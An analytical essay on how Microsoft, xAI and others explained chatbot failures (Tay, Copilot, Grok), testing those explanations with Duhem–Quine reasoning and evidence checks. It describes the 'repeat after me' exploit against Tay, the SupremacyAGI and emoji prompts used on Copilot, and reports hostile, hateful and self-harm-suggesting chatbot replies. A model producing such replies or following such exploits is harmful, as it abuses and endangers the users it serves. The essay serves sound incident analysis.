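# How developers explained chatbot incidents, from Tay to Grok, and whether the evidence bore them out

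## What an explanation of a chatbot failure claims, and how it can be checked

Chatbots occasionally produce hateful, threatening or absurd text, and the developer then usually publishes a statement that names a cause. In 2016 Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" for the racist posts of Tay, its Twitter chatbot, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

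Each company gave up one assumption and kept the rest. Microsoft stopped assuming that the public would use Tay in good faith. The reporter summed up its message as nurture, not nature: Tay had picked up its views from people on the internet, so they were at fault and the design didn't need to change. xAI stopped assuming that the code around Grok worked properly, but said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", so anyone who accepts its account has no reason to think worse of the model.

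A safety claim underlies both statements. This is a developer's stated or implied assurance about how its chatbot will behave in use. A safety claim seldom predicts a particular output without auxiliary assumptions, such as "the instructions were the intended ones" or "users were not trying to break it". When a developer explains a failure by one of these assumptions, it is saying that the assumption was false and that the safety claim may still be true.

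### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a model, a very large trained network that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. The developer first trains the model on huge collections of text, then trains it further to answer questions, keep a certain tone and decline certain requests. This later training is called post-training. Both stages change the same network, so a developer who blames post-training is blaming the model, even if the statement seems to describe only a late adjustment.

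The other layers lie outside the network. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes without any training. Many chatbots also use retrieved text, which software fetches from web pages or social media posts and adds to what the model reads. Surrounding code selects the version of the system prompt, chooses and orders the posts, and sends the answer to the user. Filters inspect text going in or coming out and block some of it. The user's messages are the only layer that the developer does not write or choose. The model receives the system prompt, the retrieved text and the messages as one long text with markers between the parts, so a change in one part can alter how it responds to another.

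An explanation of a failure picks out one of these layers, but the choice is not clear-cut, because the layers affect each other. xAI described a code path, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* described an outdated instruction in the system prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that Grok's training and the material it aggregates had likely played a role. These descriptions can all be true. Faulty code can insert an old instruction and a retrieved post can supply the hateful content, but the model must still follow the instruction and repeat the content.

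In its first response to the same episode, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). A filter of this kind limits what reaches the public but doesn't change what the model writes. A missing filter can therefore explain why people saw a hateful post, but not why the model wrote it.

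### Why a bad output does not locate the fault

Pierre Duhem described this logical difficulty in physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book he published in 1906. He argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it also requires other theories, including those used to interpret the instruments. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", Duhem wrote.

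Duhem's best-known case concerns light. In the nineteenth century, some physicists held that light consists of fast particles, and others that it consists of waves. The particle theory, as Newton and his successors had worked it out, implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many took this as the end of the particle theory. Duhem objected that Foucault had refuted only the combination of the particle idea with particular assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles. A physicist determined to keep the particles could have looked for other assumptions about the forces.

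The argument carries over to chatbots directly. Let S be the safety claim, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions, and O the statement that the output is acceptable. Then:

(S ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

¬O

therefore ¬S ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ

If the safety claim and all the auxiliary assumptions together imply an acceptable output, and the output is not acceptable, then at least one of them is false. It may be the safety claim, an auxiliary assumption, or several of these at once. Readers can easily miss the last possibility because a public statement tends to name one cause, and they then stop looking for others.

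Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, puts Newton's theory into the same form, with three laws of motion, the law of gravity and a list of auxiliaries (for instance, that no force except gravity acts on the planets). He notes that Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, is an exception. It needs no auxiliaries, so enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it. Safety claims can be of either kind. If a company promised that its chatbot would never print a racial slur, a single slur would refute the promise, regardless of who provoked it or what the code was doing. If the company says only that it has trained the model to avoid hateful text, a slur alone doesn't show that the claim is false. Someone would also have to check the instructions, the retrieved posts and the messages, and the company can keep its claim by giving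 up an assumption about any of these.

Duhem confined his argument to physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to everything people believe in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", so we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, even if we have to plead hallucination. Quine thought people seldom go that far because they prefer the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least. Developers share this preference and also have a practical reason for it. Deleting a line from a system prompt takes minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer and withdrawing one loses customers. The explanation that disturbs the fewest beliefs is therefore also the easiest to act on, and an outsider cannot tell from the choice of explanation alone which of these reasons led the developer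 to it.

Philosophers often combine Duhem's and Quine's arguments as the Duhem–Quine thesis, though Gillies calls the label something of a misnomer. Only a modest version is needed for chatbots. An explanation of a failure rests on a short list of assumptions, most of them about identifiable layers of the system, and any of them could be false. This does not make every explanation equally good. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting the rest of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes questions that the available evidence leaves open from questions that all possible evidence would leave open. The cause of a chatbot's outburst is generally open only because of the evidence available. Logs, old prompts and saved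 copies of the model would help greatly in finding it, but the developer holds them.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the seat of the illness from symptoms of the whole body. A chatbot's developer is much closer to the watchmaker. Its engineers can restore the previous day's system prompt, switch off retrieval or put in a different model, and then run the same messages again, though the network itself is harder to take apart. An outsider who has only screenshots must infer the cause from the chatbot's replies, as the doctor does from symptoms.

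### When blaming an auxiliary assumption is legitimate

The standard pair of examples comes from astronomy. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and gave up an auxiliary assumption, that there were only seven planets. They calculated the position and mass an eighth planet would need to pull Uranus off course. In 1846, observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

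The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun also crept forward slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity, explained the discrepancy in 1915. It gave an extra advance of 42.89 seconds of arc per century, against the 41.24 (give or take 2.09) that Simon Newcomb had reported in 1898. Gillies observes that the two anomalies looked very much alike at the start, but the first was resolved by a new auxiliary assumption and Mercury's by a new theory.

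Leverrier's second proposal had the same form as his first. He blamed the same auxiliary assumption for the same sort of reason, and he said where to look. Astronomers could tell that the second proposal was wrong only by looking. The discovery of Neptune also shows why we shouldn't conclude too much from a success. It answered one objection to Newton's theory, but the theory was false all along, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks.

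An explanation of a chatbot failure deserves suspicion when it gives nobody a way to check it. Popper (1962), in *Science*, the opening chapter of his *Conjectures and Refutations*, wrote that people can always rescue a refuted theory by adding an ad hoc assumption, one introduced only for that purpose, but that they do so at the risk of "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status". *Falsifiability*, an earlier chapter from his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, says to accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. The same chapter lists other ways to protect a theory, such as changing the definitions or doubting the observer, though Popper allows that such doubt is sometimes right. A developer who says that a user manipulated the chatbot into a hateful answer is making this kind of defense, and whether it is fair depends on what the user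 typed.

Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, turned Popper's rule into a test for a series of revisions. A revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of what it predicts turns out to be true. A series that lacks one or both qualities is degenerating. The Neptune proposal met both conditions, while the Vulcan proposal met only the first. The philosopher John Worrall likewise credits the Neptune proposal for its extra content, which other astronomers could test independently.

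*Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* calls Popper's belief in the dangers of ad hoc hypotheses unfounded and argues that it was rational to consider an eighth planet before anyone had seen it. That seems right, up to a point. A developer that says "we think it was last night's update" while engineers are still searching has done nothing wrong. It would be at fault if it left the explanation there, without giving the date and text of the change and the result of reversing it.

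An explanation of a chatbot failure is worth more if it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, a company might say that an instruction added on Monday evening told the chatbot to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. If so, the bad outputs should have started after Monday evening, they should resemble the posts they answered, and they should return if someone restores the instruction. A statement such as "an unusual error occurred" accounts for the failure but predicts nothing else.

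### Four checks

The timing check compares when the bad outputs appeared with when the named cause was present. Outsiders can often establish the first from the timestamps on public posts, but they usually depend on the developer for the second. A match is weak evidence on its own. Engineers may have made a second change the same day, or users may have rushed to provoke the chatbot once the first screenshots spread, and either would produce much the same pattern.

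In the counterexample check, investigators look for the same kind of output where the named cause was absent, such as on earlier dates or in a version of the chatbot that never received the change. One well-documented case shows that the cause was not necessary, but the change may still have made a rare output common. The result also depends on what counts as the same kind of output. A determined critic can find a resemblance between almost any two embarrassing answers, so Popper's advice to set the conditions of refutation beforehand applies here.

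In a reproduction check, someone adds or removes the named cause, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the output appears or disappears. One run is not enough, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on a second try. The useful result is how often the output appears over many runs. This fits Popper's remark in *Falsifiability* that a few stray contrary observations hardly suffice to refute a theory and that only a reproducible effect does. Outsiders can perform this check less often than any other, since they need the exact wording of the change and access to the model as it was at the time of the incident.

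The last check is the repair check, which tests whether the behaviour stayed away after the developer removed the named cause. Anyone can do this by waiting, but the result is hard to interpret because developers in a crisis rarely change only one thing. If a company deletes a bad instruction and installs a new filter on the same afternoon, the filter may be the reason the behaviour stopped.

All four depend on distinguishing the trigger of an output, which is what set it off, from the disposition, which is whatever in the model made it respond that way. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes xAI as saying that the update had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". The update and the posts are triggers. Even a complete and truthful account of them would not explain why a model that reads extremist posts under a loosened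 instruction writes extremist posts of its own, which is a question about its disposition. The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is ambiguous on this point. It can mean that engineers had altered the code and not the network, or that the network contributed nothing to the outcome. A record of what the engineers changed would establish the first claim, but testing the second requires an experiment.

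### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. A company runs a chatbot on a social network. Users collect 40 hateful outputs. The company replies that a code change had added a faulty line to the system prompt, that the line was live for 16 hours, and that the model was not at fault. Six of the 40 outputs date from before the change, and the other 34 fall within the 16 hours. The company then allows an outside group to rerun a fixed set of 100 messages under different conditions, with these results:

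| | With the new line | Without the new line |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 30 bad outputs in 100 | 2 bad outputs in 100 |
| Another company's model | 0 bad outputs in 100 | not run |

The six early outputs appeared before the line was added, so the line cannot have caused them, and the company's explanation covers at most 34 outputs, or 85 per cent. The six are also counterexamples, because the chatbot produced the same kind of output without the named cause. How strongly the other 34 support the company's explanation depends on the period over which the six appeared, which the company has not given. The hourly rate rose nearly sixfold after the change if the six appeared in the 16 hours just before it, and about 250-fold if they were scattered over the previous 30 days. Even the larger increase could be partly due to users who looked for bad answers once word had spread.

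The rerun removes that doubt because it used the same messages each time. Adding the line raised the rate from 2 in 100 to 30 in 100. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the 28-point difference is about 9 points either way, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the line was a real cause. If the public's messages resembled the test messages, roughly 28 of every 30 bad outputs during the 16 hours, or about 32 of the 34, would not have occurred without the line.

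The two bad outputs without the line are few but awkward for the company. Like the six early cases, they show that this model sometimes produces hateful text when nothing is wrong with its instructions. Deleting the line will therefore not stop such outputs entirely. Two in a hundred is compatible with a true rate from well under 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The other company's model, given the same faulty line and messages, produced 0 bad outputs in 100, so its true rate is very probably below 3 in 100, far from 30. The line was therefore not sufficient by itself to produce the outputs. Without the line, the company's own model produced only 2. The high rate needed both the line as a trigger and a model disposed to act on it in this way, so it makes no sense to divide the 30 between them. Swapping the whole model cannot show whether the disposition came from the first training or from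 post-training. To find that out, the company would have to test an earlier copy of its own network.

### Four verdicts

An explanation is borne out if at least one available check could have contradicted it and none did. It is partly borne out if the named cause contributed but doesn't explain all of the outputs, or if the developer was right about the trigger but wrongly ruled something else out. It is contradicted if the evidence shows that the named cause was absent or made no difference. It is not testable from outside if only the developer has the evidence needed to check it.

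The evidence partly supports the invented company's explanation. The engineers were right about the line, but their account doesn't explain the six early outputs, and the test with the other model counts against their statement that their own model was not at fault. If the company had said only that the line set off most of the outputs, the evidence would have fully supported that claim.

These verdicts apply to explanations, not to chatbots. A developer can be right about what caused one bad day even if its broader safety claim is false, just as Newton's theory correctly predicted Neptune but was still false. If a developer's explanation fails, that does not establish that the model was to blame, because that rival explanation has to pass its own checks. A verdict of "not testable from outside" is not a finding of dishonesty. If the invented company had not published the line or the hours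 it was live, and had not let anyone rerun the messages, an outsider with the same 40 outputs could not have checked the company's account of the change, however accurate it was.

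## Hostile users: Microsoft's account of Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in what it called "conversational understanding". The chatbot wrote like a 19-year-old American girl and replied to people on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and promised on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to Walker (2016), one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed on launch day that the chatbot would learn to speak to users more appropriately.

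Microsoft never explained publicly how this learning worked. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the company had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular people. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Microsoft designed Tay to incorporate text from its conversations with users. If Tay only remembered what each person had told it, a hostile user could spoil little beyond their own conversation, but if it added users' phrases to a pool it drew on for all its replies, a determined group could change what it wrote to everybody else.

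Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in the roughly 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline, an average of about 100 a minute and far too many for anyone to read in advance. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts. A news report in the AI Incident Database contrasted Tay with Facebook's assistant M, whose answers were checked by people, and said that Microsoft had chosen not to use human reviewers. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you*, point out that companies build chatbots because people cannot conduct thousands or millions of personal conversations. Requiring human approval for each tweet would have defeated that purpose.

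### Three statements in two days

On Thursday 24 March, Microsoft told Business Insider that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In the full statement, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), Microsoft added that the replies reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with Tay. By Microsoft's account, Tay had learned from its users, some of whom were unpleasant, and nothing had malfunctioned. The company said it was making adjustments.

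Microsoft also gave reporters a stronger version of its explanation that day, blaming "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". DW's *A racist machine* (2016) printed this wording, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* dates it to Thursday.

On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He also apologised, admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility. But he never described the vulnerability, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out.

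Lee gave up the auxiliary assumption that the public would act in good faith, but his account relies on two others. One is that the tests before launch had covered the abuse Tay would meet. Lee wrote that his team had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which may not be the same as testing it against people who want the experience to be bad. He conceded that the team had not prepared for "this specific attack", but otherwise defended its preparation.

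The remaining assumption was that experience in China would carry over. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot there, XiaoIce, which by Fortune's count had talked to 15 million people on the social network Weibo, and Lee hoped that Tay would repeat its success. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some journalists called XiaoIce the nicer or kinder of the two. The comparison gives Microsoft's account some support, since a related system apparently ran for more than a year without a comparable scandal. But it is weak evidence, because XiaoIce differed from Tay in language, platform and source material as well as users, and it operated on a network with much tighter limits on speech.

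### The evidence for an attack

Hostile users did organise, some of them in public. The most detailed timeline comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University. He found that a thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that if someone told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever that person wrote next. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that the command worked.

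Thomas doesn't give a time zone for these posts. Tay stayed online for about seven hours after the instructions appeared if the times are Eastern, as the Verge's midnight presumably is, or about four hours if they are Pacific. Either would have given users enough time to dictate many tweets.

The security writer Davi Ottenheimer had pointed Thomas to the command. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he described how people used it. A user typed the command, Tay agreed to do its best, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that the words appeared to be Tay's own. Ottenheimer claimed that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that almost all the objectionable ones had been dictated.

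That is the best evidence for Microsoft's account, but it is weaker than it sounds. Ottenheimer did not publish a count or say what he treated as objectionable, and he described the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. The Verge's reporter also searched Tay's tweets and concluded only that "many" of the nastiest came from Tay copying users. The tweets are now very hard to recheck. According to Mind Matters (2018), Microsoft deleted virtually all of them, and some of the few that survive as screenshots could be fakes.

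"Coordinated" is fair if it means people shared a method and encouraged each other to use it, but misleading if it suggests planning or technical skill. One person found the command by accident, another passed it on, and anyone could join in by typing three words.

The tweets that users dictated provide almost no evidence of what Tay had learned, because a program that repeats any text will repeat hateful text. The fault in those cases lay in a feature that somebody at Microsoft had built or left switched on. Ottenheimer called the feature a backdoor, and Thomas blamed poor quality control.

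In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), Thomas inferred that the command came from ALICE, a free library of chatbot rules from the early 2000s or earlier. The evidence doesn't really support this. He found a rule for "repeat after me" in one copy of the library, but its scripted reply was to stop playing word games. In the online version he tried, the same phrase produced only three dots. A related command, "repeat this", did make ALICE echo the user, so designers of such programs had thought of the feature before. Only Microsoft could confirm whether Tay used any of that code, and it hasn't said.

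### Offensive replies that nobody dictated

The command cannot account for everything offensive that Tay wrote. In the best-known counterexample, a user asked during an ordinary conversation whether the British comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas, who had been arguing that the command was behind the worst tweets, checked a saved copy of the conversation and accepted that nobody had dictated this one, though he thought it milder than the others. His concession is stronger evidence than the many news reports that repeated the line, because it went against his own argument.

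The Verge reported that Tay called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a stunning and beautiful woman in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another, and that nobody had asked it to repeat either statement. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which Tay, asked whether the Holocaust had happened, replied that "it was made up". The reply fits the question so well that it does not look like text a user told Tay to repeat, but a screenshot cannot prove that it wasn't.

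These few cases don't show how often Tay wrote such things unaided. Even if only one in every thousand of its roughly 96,000 tweets had been offensive, there would have been about 96 of them, and thousands of people were looking out for them.

Hostile users might be responsible even for a reply they didn't dictate, if Tay had picked up the words from them earlier in the day. Ethics Unwrapped's *Tay's Trespasses* (2025) gives a likely example. A user suggested to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted this as a fact. That order of events is consistent with Tay having learned the claim from the user. But DW quotes a version of the tweet that begins with "Okay", which sounds more like Tay agreeing with the person it was talking to than repeating something it had learned earlier. The idea was also common online well before March 2016, so Tay's training data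 may have contained it.

Thomas at first believed that text users dictated to Tay entered its vocabulary and spread into other conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day, after searching for an example and finding none, but it has become the standard account in computer security. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, part of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft recommended to security analysts, lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, or corrupting a system through the material it learns from. A later version of the entry, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, adds that users did this with "repeat after me" and that Tay then used the language unprompted on innocent people.

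The catalogue entry is not independent confirmation, because it cites only Lee's post and a 2019 magazine article. Neither version identifies a phrase that somebody dictated and Tay later reused. Poisoning of this kind is possible. Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned racist within a day or two of going live, and who used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic user. Microsoft could have looked for the same pattern in Tay's logs, but it has published no such analysis.

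In *TayAndYou*, the programmer who writes as Smerity argued instead that Tay was "toxic before human contact". He found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and said that most of the replies that attracted attention were near copies of older text. He thought it quite possible that Tay learned nothing while live. If he is right, Tay already contained the hateful material at launch, although Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" its data. But Smerity doesn't list the replies he checked, so it is hard to assess his claim that most were near copies.

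The Gervais reply shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft's 'Artificial Intelligence' Twitter Bot Tay Turns Nazi, Is Shut Down*, the idea that Hitler invented atheism is an old internet joke. The joke may have been in Tay's training data, or a user may have sent it to Tay that afternoon. Thomas thought Tay had composed the sentence as a whole, connecting Gervais, Hitler and atheism without understanding how they relate. If so, the trolls played no part in it unless they supplied the joke.

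Lee didn't say whether the vulnerability was the command or live learning, so readers can fit almost any offensive tweet into his explanation. Popper saw the same defect in ad hoc assumptions. If Lee meant the command, the Gervais reply contradicts the claim that the attack explains what Tay wrote. If he meant live learning, Tay's language should have got worse as the day went on, and its worst phrases should be traceable to particular users. Microsoft could check both predictions.

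### Tay's return and its successor

Lee promised to bring Tay back only once Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay reappeared on 30 March, five days later. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again and said it had put the bot online by accident during testing.

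Prospect found the chatbot "still frisky". But the episode is almost no help in judging whether Microsoft had fixed Tay, because the company didn't say what it had changed by then or whether the version released by accident included the changes. Boasting about cannabis is also a different kind of failure from praising Hitler, and we don't know what message prompted the boast. The episode shows only that Tay could embarrass Microsoft without a campaign like the one on 23 March.

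Microsoft never officially relaunched Tay. In December 2016 it released a successor, Zo, first on Kik. The following year a BuzzFeed News reporter got Zo to call the Quran violent in a conversation about healthcare, and to make a remark about Osama bin Laden. The reporter was looking for a story, and so was not quite an innocent user, but was one person in a private chat rather than a crowd using the same trick. Microsoft had also had months to prepare for hostile users. It may have changed a great deal between the two chatbots, so Zo's answers don't show what caused Tay's tweets, but they make it harder to believe that a coordinated attack was Microsoft's only problem.

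### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Lee ended his post by saying that Microsoft would do everything it could to limit technical exploits but could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". That is true of any product, but it leaves open whether Microsoft should have predicted this misuse. Most people who commented at the time thought it should have.

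Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. MIT Technology Review commented that Tay's behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft", given how people act online. *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016) said that the company should have known better because the established state of the art was higher, but gave it credit for owning its mistake. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported that developers usually taught chatbots not to repeat words like "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard.

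Tay's own behaviour supports the critics. It gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. It also sent several users almost identical messages condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn. The Washington Post suspected that staff had stepped in during the day, after Tay had seemed to endorse the campaign, while Thomas believed that Microsoft had written the rule behind these messages in advance. The Garner answers, at least, look prepared. Someone at Microsoft evidently expected people to raise inflammatory subjects with Tay, so the company cannot have assumed that all its users would be friendly. But it had no comparable block on Nazism, and no check on text that Tay was about to repeat.

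The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) observes that when an AI learns bad behaviour from trolls, people tend to blame the trolls and not the designers who failed to make it troll-proof. The article doesn't necessarily object to this leniency towards designers, but asks whether we would feel the same about a system that did something more important than send juvenile tweets.

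Scholars disagree partly about what it means for a chatbot to act. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, studied what people said about Tay. They argue that we can understand its collapse only through "symbiotic agency", the idea that people and a technology act together, guided by what people imagine the technology can do. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether Tay or its users produced the tweets. The concept fits the event well, since users probed Tay because they believed it could learn. But it doesn't establish who was responsible, and Neff and Nagy's evidence concerns how people saw Tay, not how its software worked.

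Bryson is firmer about responsibility. She contrasts Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who, by her account, told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots had misunderstood agency. Bryson replied that moral agency is a very small part of agency. A bot can act on the world without being answerable for what it does, and in her view its author remains answerable. This position is compatible with Neff and Nagy's description of how the tweets came about.

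People at Microsoft later described Tay more as a lesson than as an attack. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said it had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI and taught Microsoft about accountability. Diana Kelley, who worked on cybersecurity at Microsoft, said in 2019 that learning from Tay had been an important part of expanding the team's knowledge. Neither added any information about the vulnerability. The episode weakened the excuse of hostile users for later incidents, because after March 2016 no developer could call this kind of abuse unforeseeable. That includes Microsoft and xAI, which both blamed users for incidents years later.

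### Verdict

The thread on /pol/, the instructions for the command and the dictated tweets support Microsoft's claim that there was a coordinated attack, provided that "coordinated" means only that people shared a trick in public.

The evidence only partly supports Microsoft's claim that the attack explains what Tay wrote. The attack probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, though this relies on reports from two or three people who searched them in the first few days. It doesn't account for the Gervais reply or the remark about Jenner unless Tay had learned those words from hostile users that day, and nobody has produced evidence that it had. Outsiders can't test whether Tay learned anything from its attackers. Microsoft could settle much of the question by publishing the 96,000 tweets with the messages they answered. A simple search would then show how many of the offensive ones followed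 the words "repeat after me".

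## Hostile users again: Copilot in 2024 and Grok in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft blamed users again in February 2024, almost eight years after Tay. People were posting hostile replies from Copilot, its assistant formerly called Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that Microsoft investigated the examples and attributed them to a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". The company added that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended".

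In 2024 Microsoft said that the people who received these replies had set out to defeat its safeguards, and that nobody else would receive them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and it mattered more to customers because Microsoft was then building Copilot into Windows, Office and its security software. It was also a bolder claim than Peter Lee made about Tay, when he admitted an oversight and apologised for it.

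### What people asked Copilot

Windows Central covered a prompt that users passed around to provoke Copilot. In some replies, Copilot claimed to be SupremacyAGI, a self-aware system that had surpassed human intelligence and made itself humanity's "supreme leader". The prompt already contained the name, so Copilot was continuing a story that the user had begun. Microsoft called the replies "an exploit, not a feature", The Daily Dot reported. That description is reasonable, since users would not call Copilot SupremacyAGI by accident.

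Another prompt, which spread on Reddit, is harder to classify. A user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, and then did it three more times before writing, "I don't care if you live or die." The phrase "crafted to bypass our safety systems" describes this prompt poorly, because a request to avoid emojis contains nothing that a safety system would need to block, and somebody with a real aversion could make it in good faith. The claimed condition is improbable, though, and many of the people who copied the prompt were plainly testing the chatbot.

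Colin Fraser, a data scientist, published a conversation in which he asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he didn't, and closed with a devil emoji. Fraser denied tricking it, telling Davalos and Bass, "There wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky about the way that I did that."

Fraser's denial is too strong. A Gizmodo reporter read the whole conversation for *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* and found that Fraser seemed to be trying to confuse the chatbot at one point. He asked more than two dozen questions in a single message, and one message implied that Copilot had already called itself the Joker, although he had not mentioned the character before.

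The order of events still counts against Microsoft's explanation. Fraser opened by asking Copilot not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks, which is close to the Reddit prompt and suggests that he was experimenting from the start. Copilot then used emojis in all six of its replies and, by Gizmodo's reading, seemed unhinged from the beginning. Messages designed to confuse the chatbot cannot explain hostility that came before them, and the opening request about emojis hardly counts as a trick.

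### Repeating the emoji prompt

Reporter Jacob Roach assumed that the Reddit screenshots were fake until he tried the prompt himself. In Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*, he described 20 or more attempts with several wordings. This informal version of the reproduction check is the most useful evidence on the case because he recorded what happened when he varied the request.

Copilot did not always turn hostile. If its answer contained no emoji, it ended the conversation and asked Roach to choose another topic. If an emoji appeared at the end of the first paragraph, the reply got worse from there each time. When Roach asked it to avoid commas, or to use only exclamation marks, it did surprisingly well. When he described his problem with emojis only as "great distress", Copilot still used them but became apologetic, not threatening.

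These results suggest that the request conflicted with Copilot's own style. Roach was using its Creative mode, which is informal and full of emojis, so Copilot was likely to use one even when asked not to. The emoji itself probably led to what came next, because a model continues its own words as well as the user's. Once the text shows somebody ignoring a plea, a grovelling apology and a display of malice are both plausible continuations. Roach could not test this explanation because he had no access to the model or its system prompt, and he did not publish how often each outcome occurred.

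He also conceded several points to Microsoft. He called the prompt a form of prompt engineering, said that an ordinary user shouldn't come across such replies, and found Copilot much harder to provoke than Bing Chat had been a year earlier. He still thought that only the guardrails had improved and that the underlying chatbot was the same, but he hadn't measured this.

Only one of his chats directed him to help for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The lack of such a referral in the others was a failure even if the hostile replies were hard to obtain. A person who mentions the condition in earnest is, on any sensible reading, using the service as intended.

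### Failures that need effort

Microsoft's best reply is that some failures do take determined effort, and that failures get more publicity than ordinary answers. Researchers have fooled many chatbots with carefully designed prompts. Users post a chatbot's threats but not its dull answers, and hundreds of others then copy the prompts that produced the threats. Screenshots therefore show almost nothing about how often a chatbot misbehaves.

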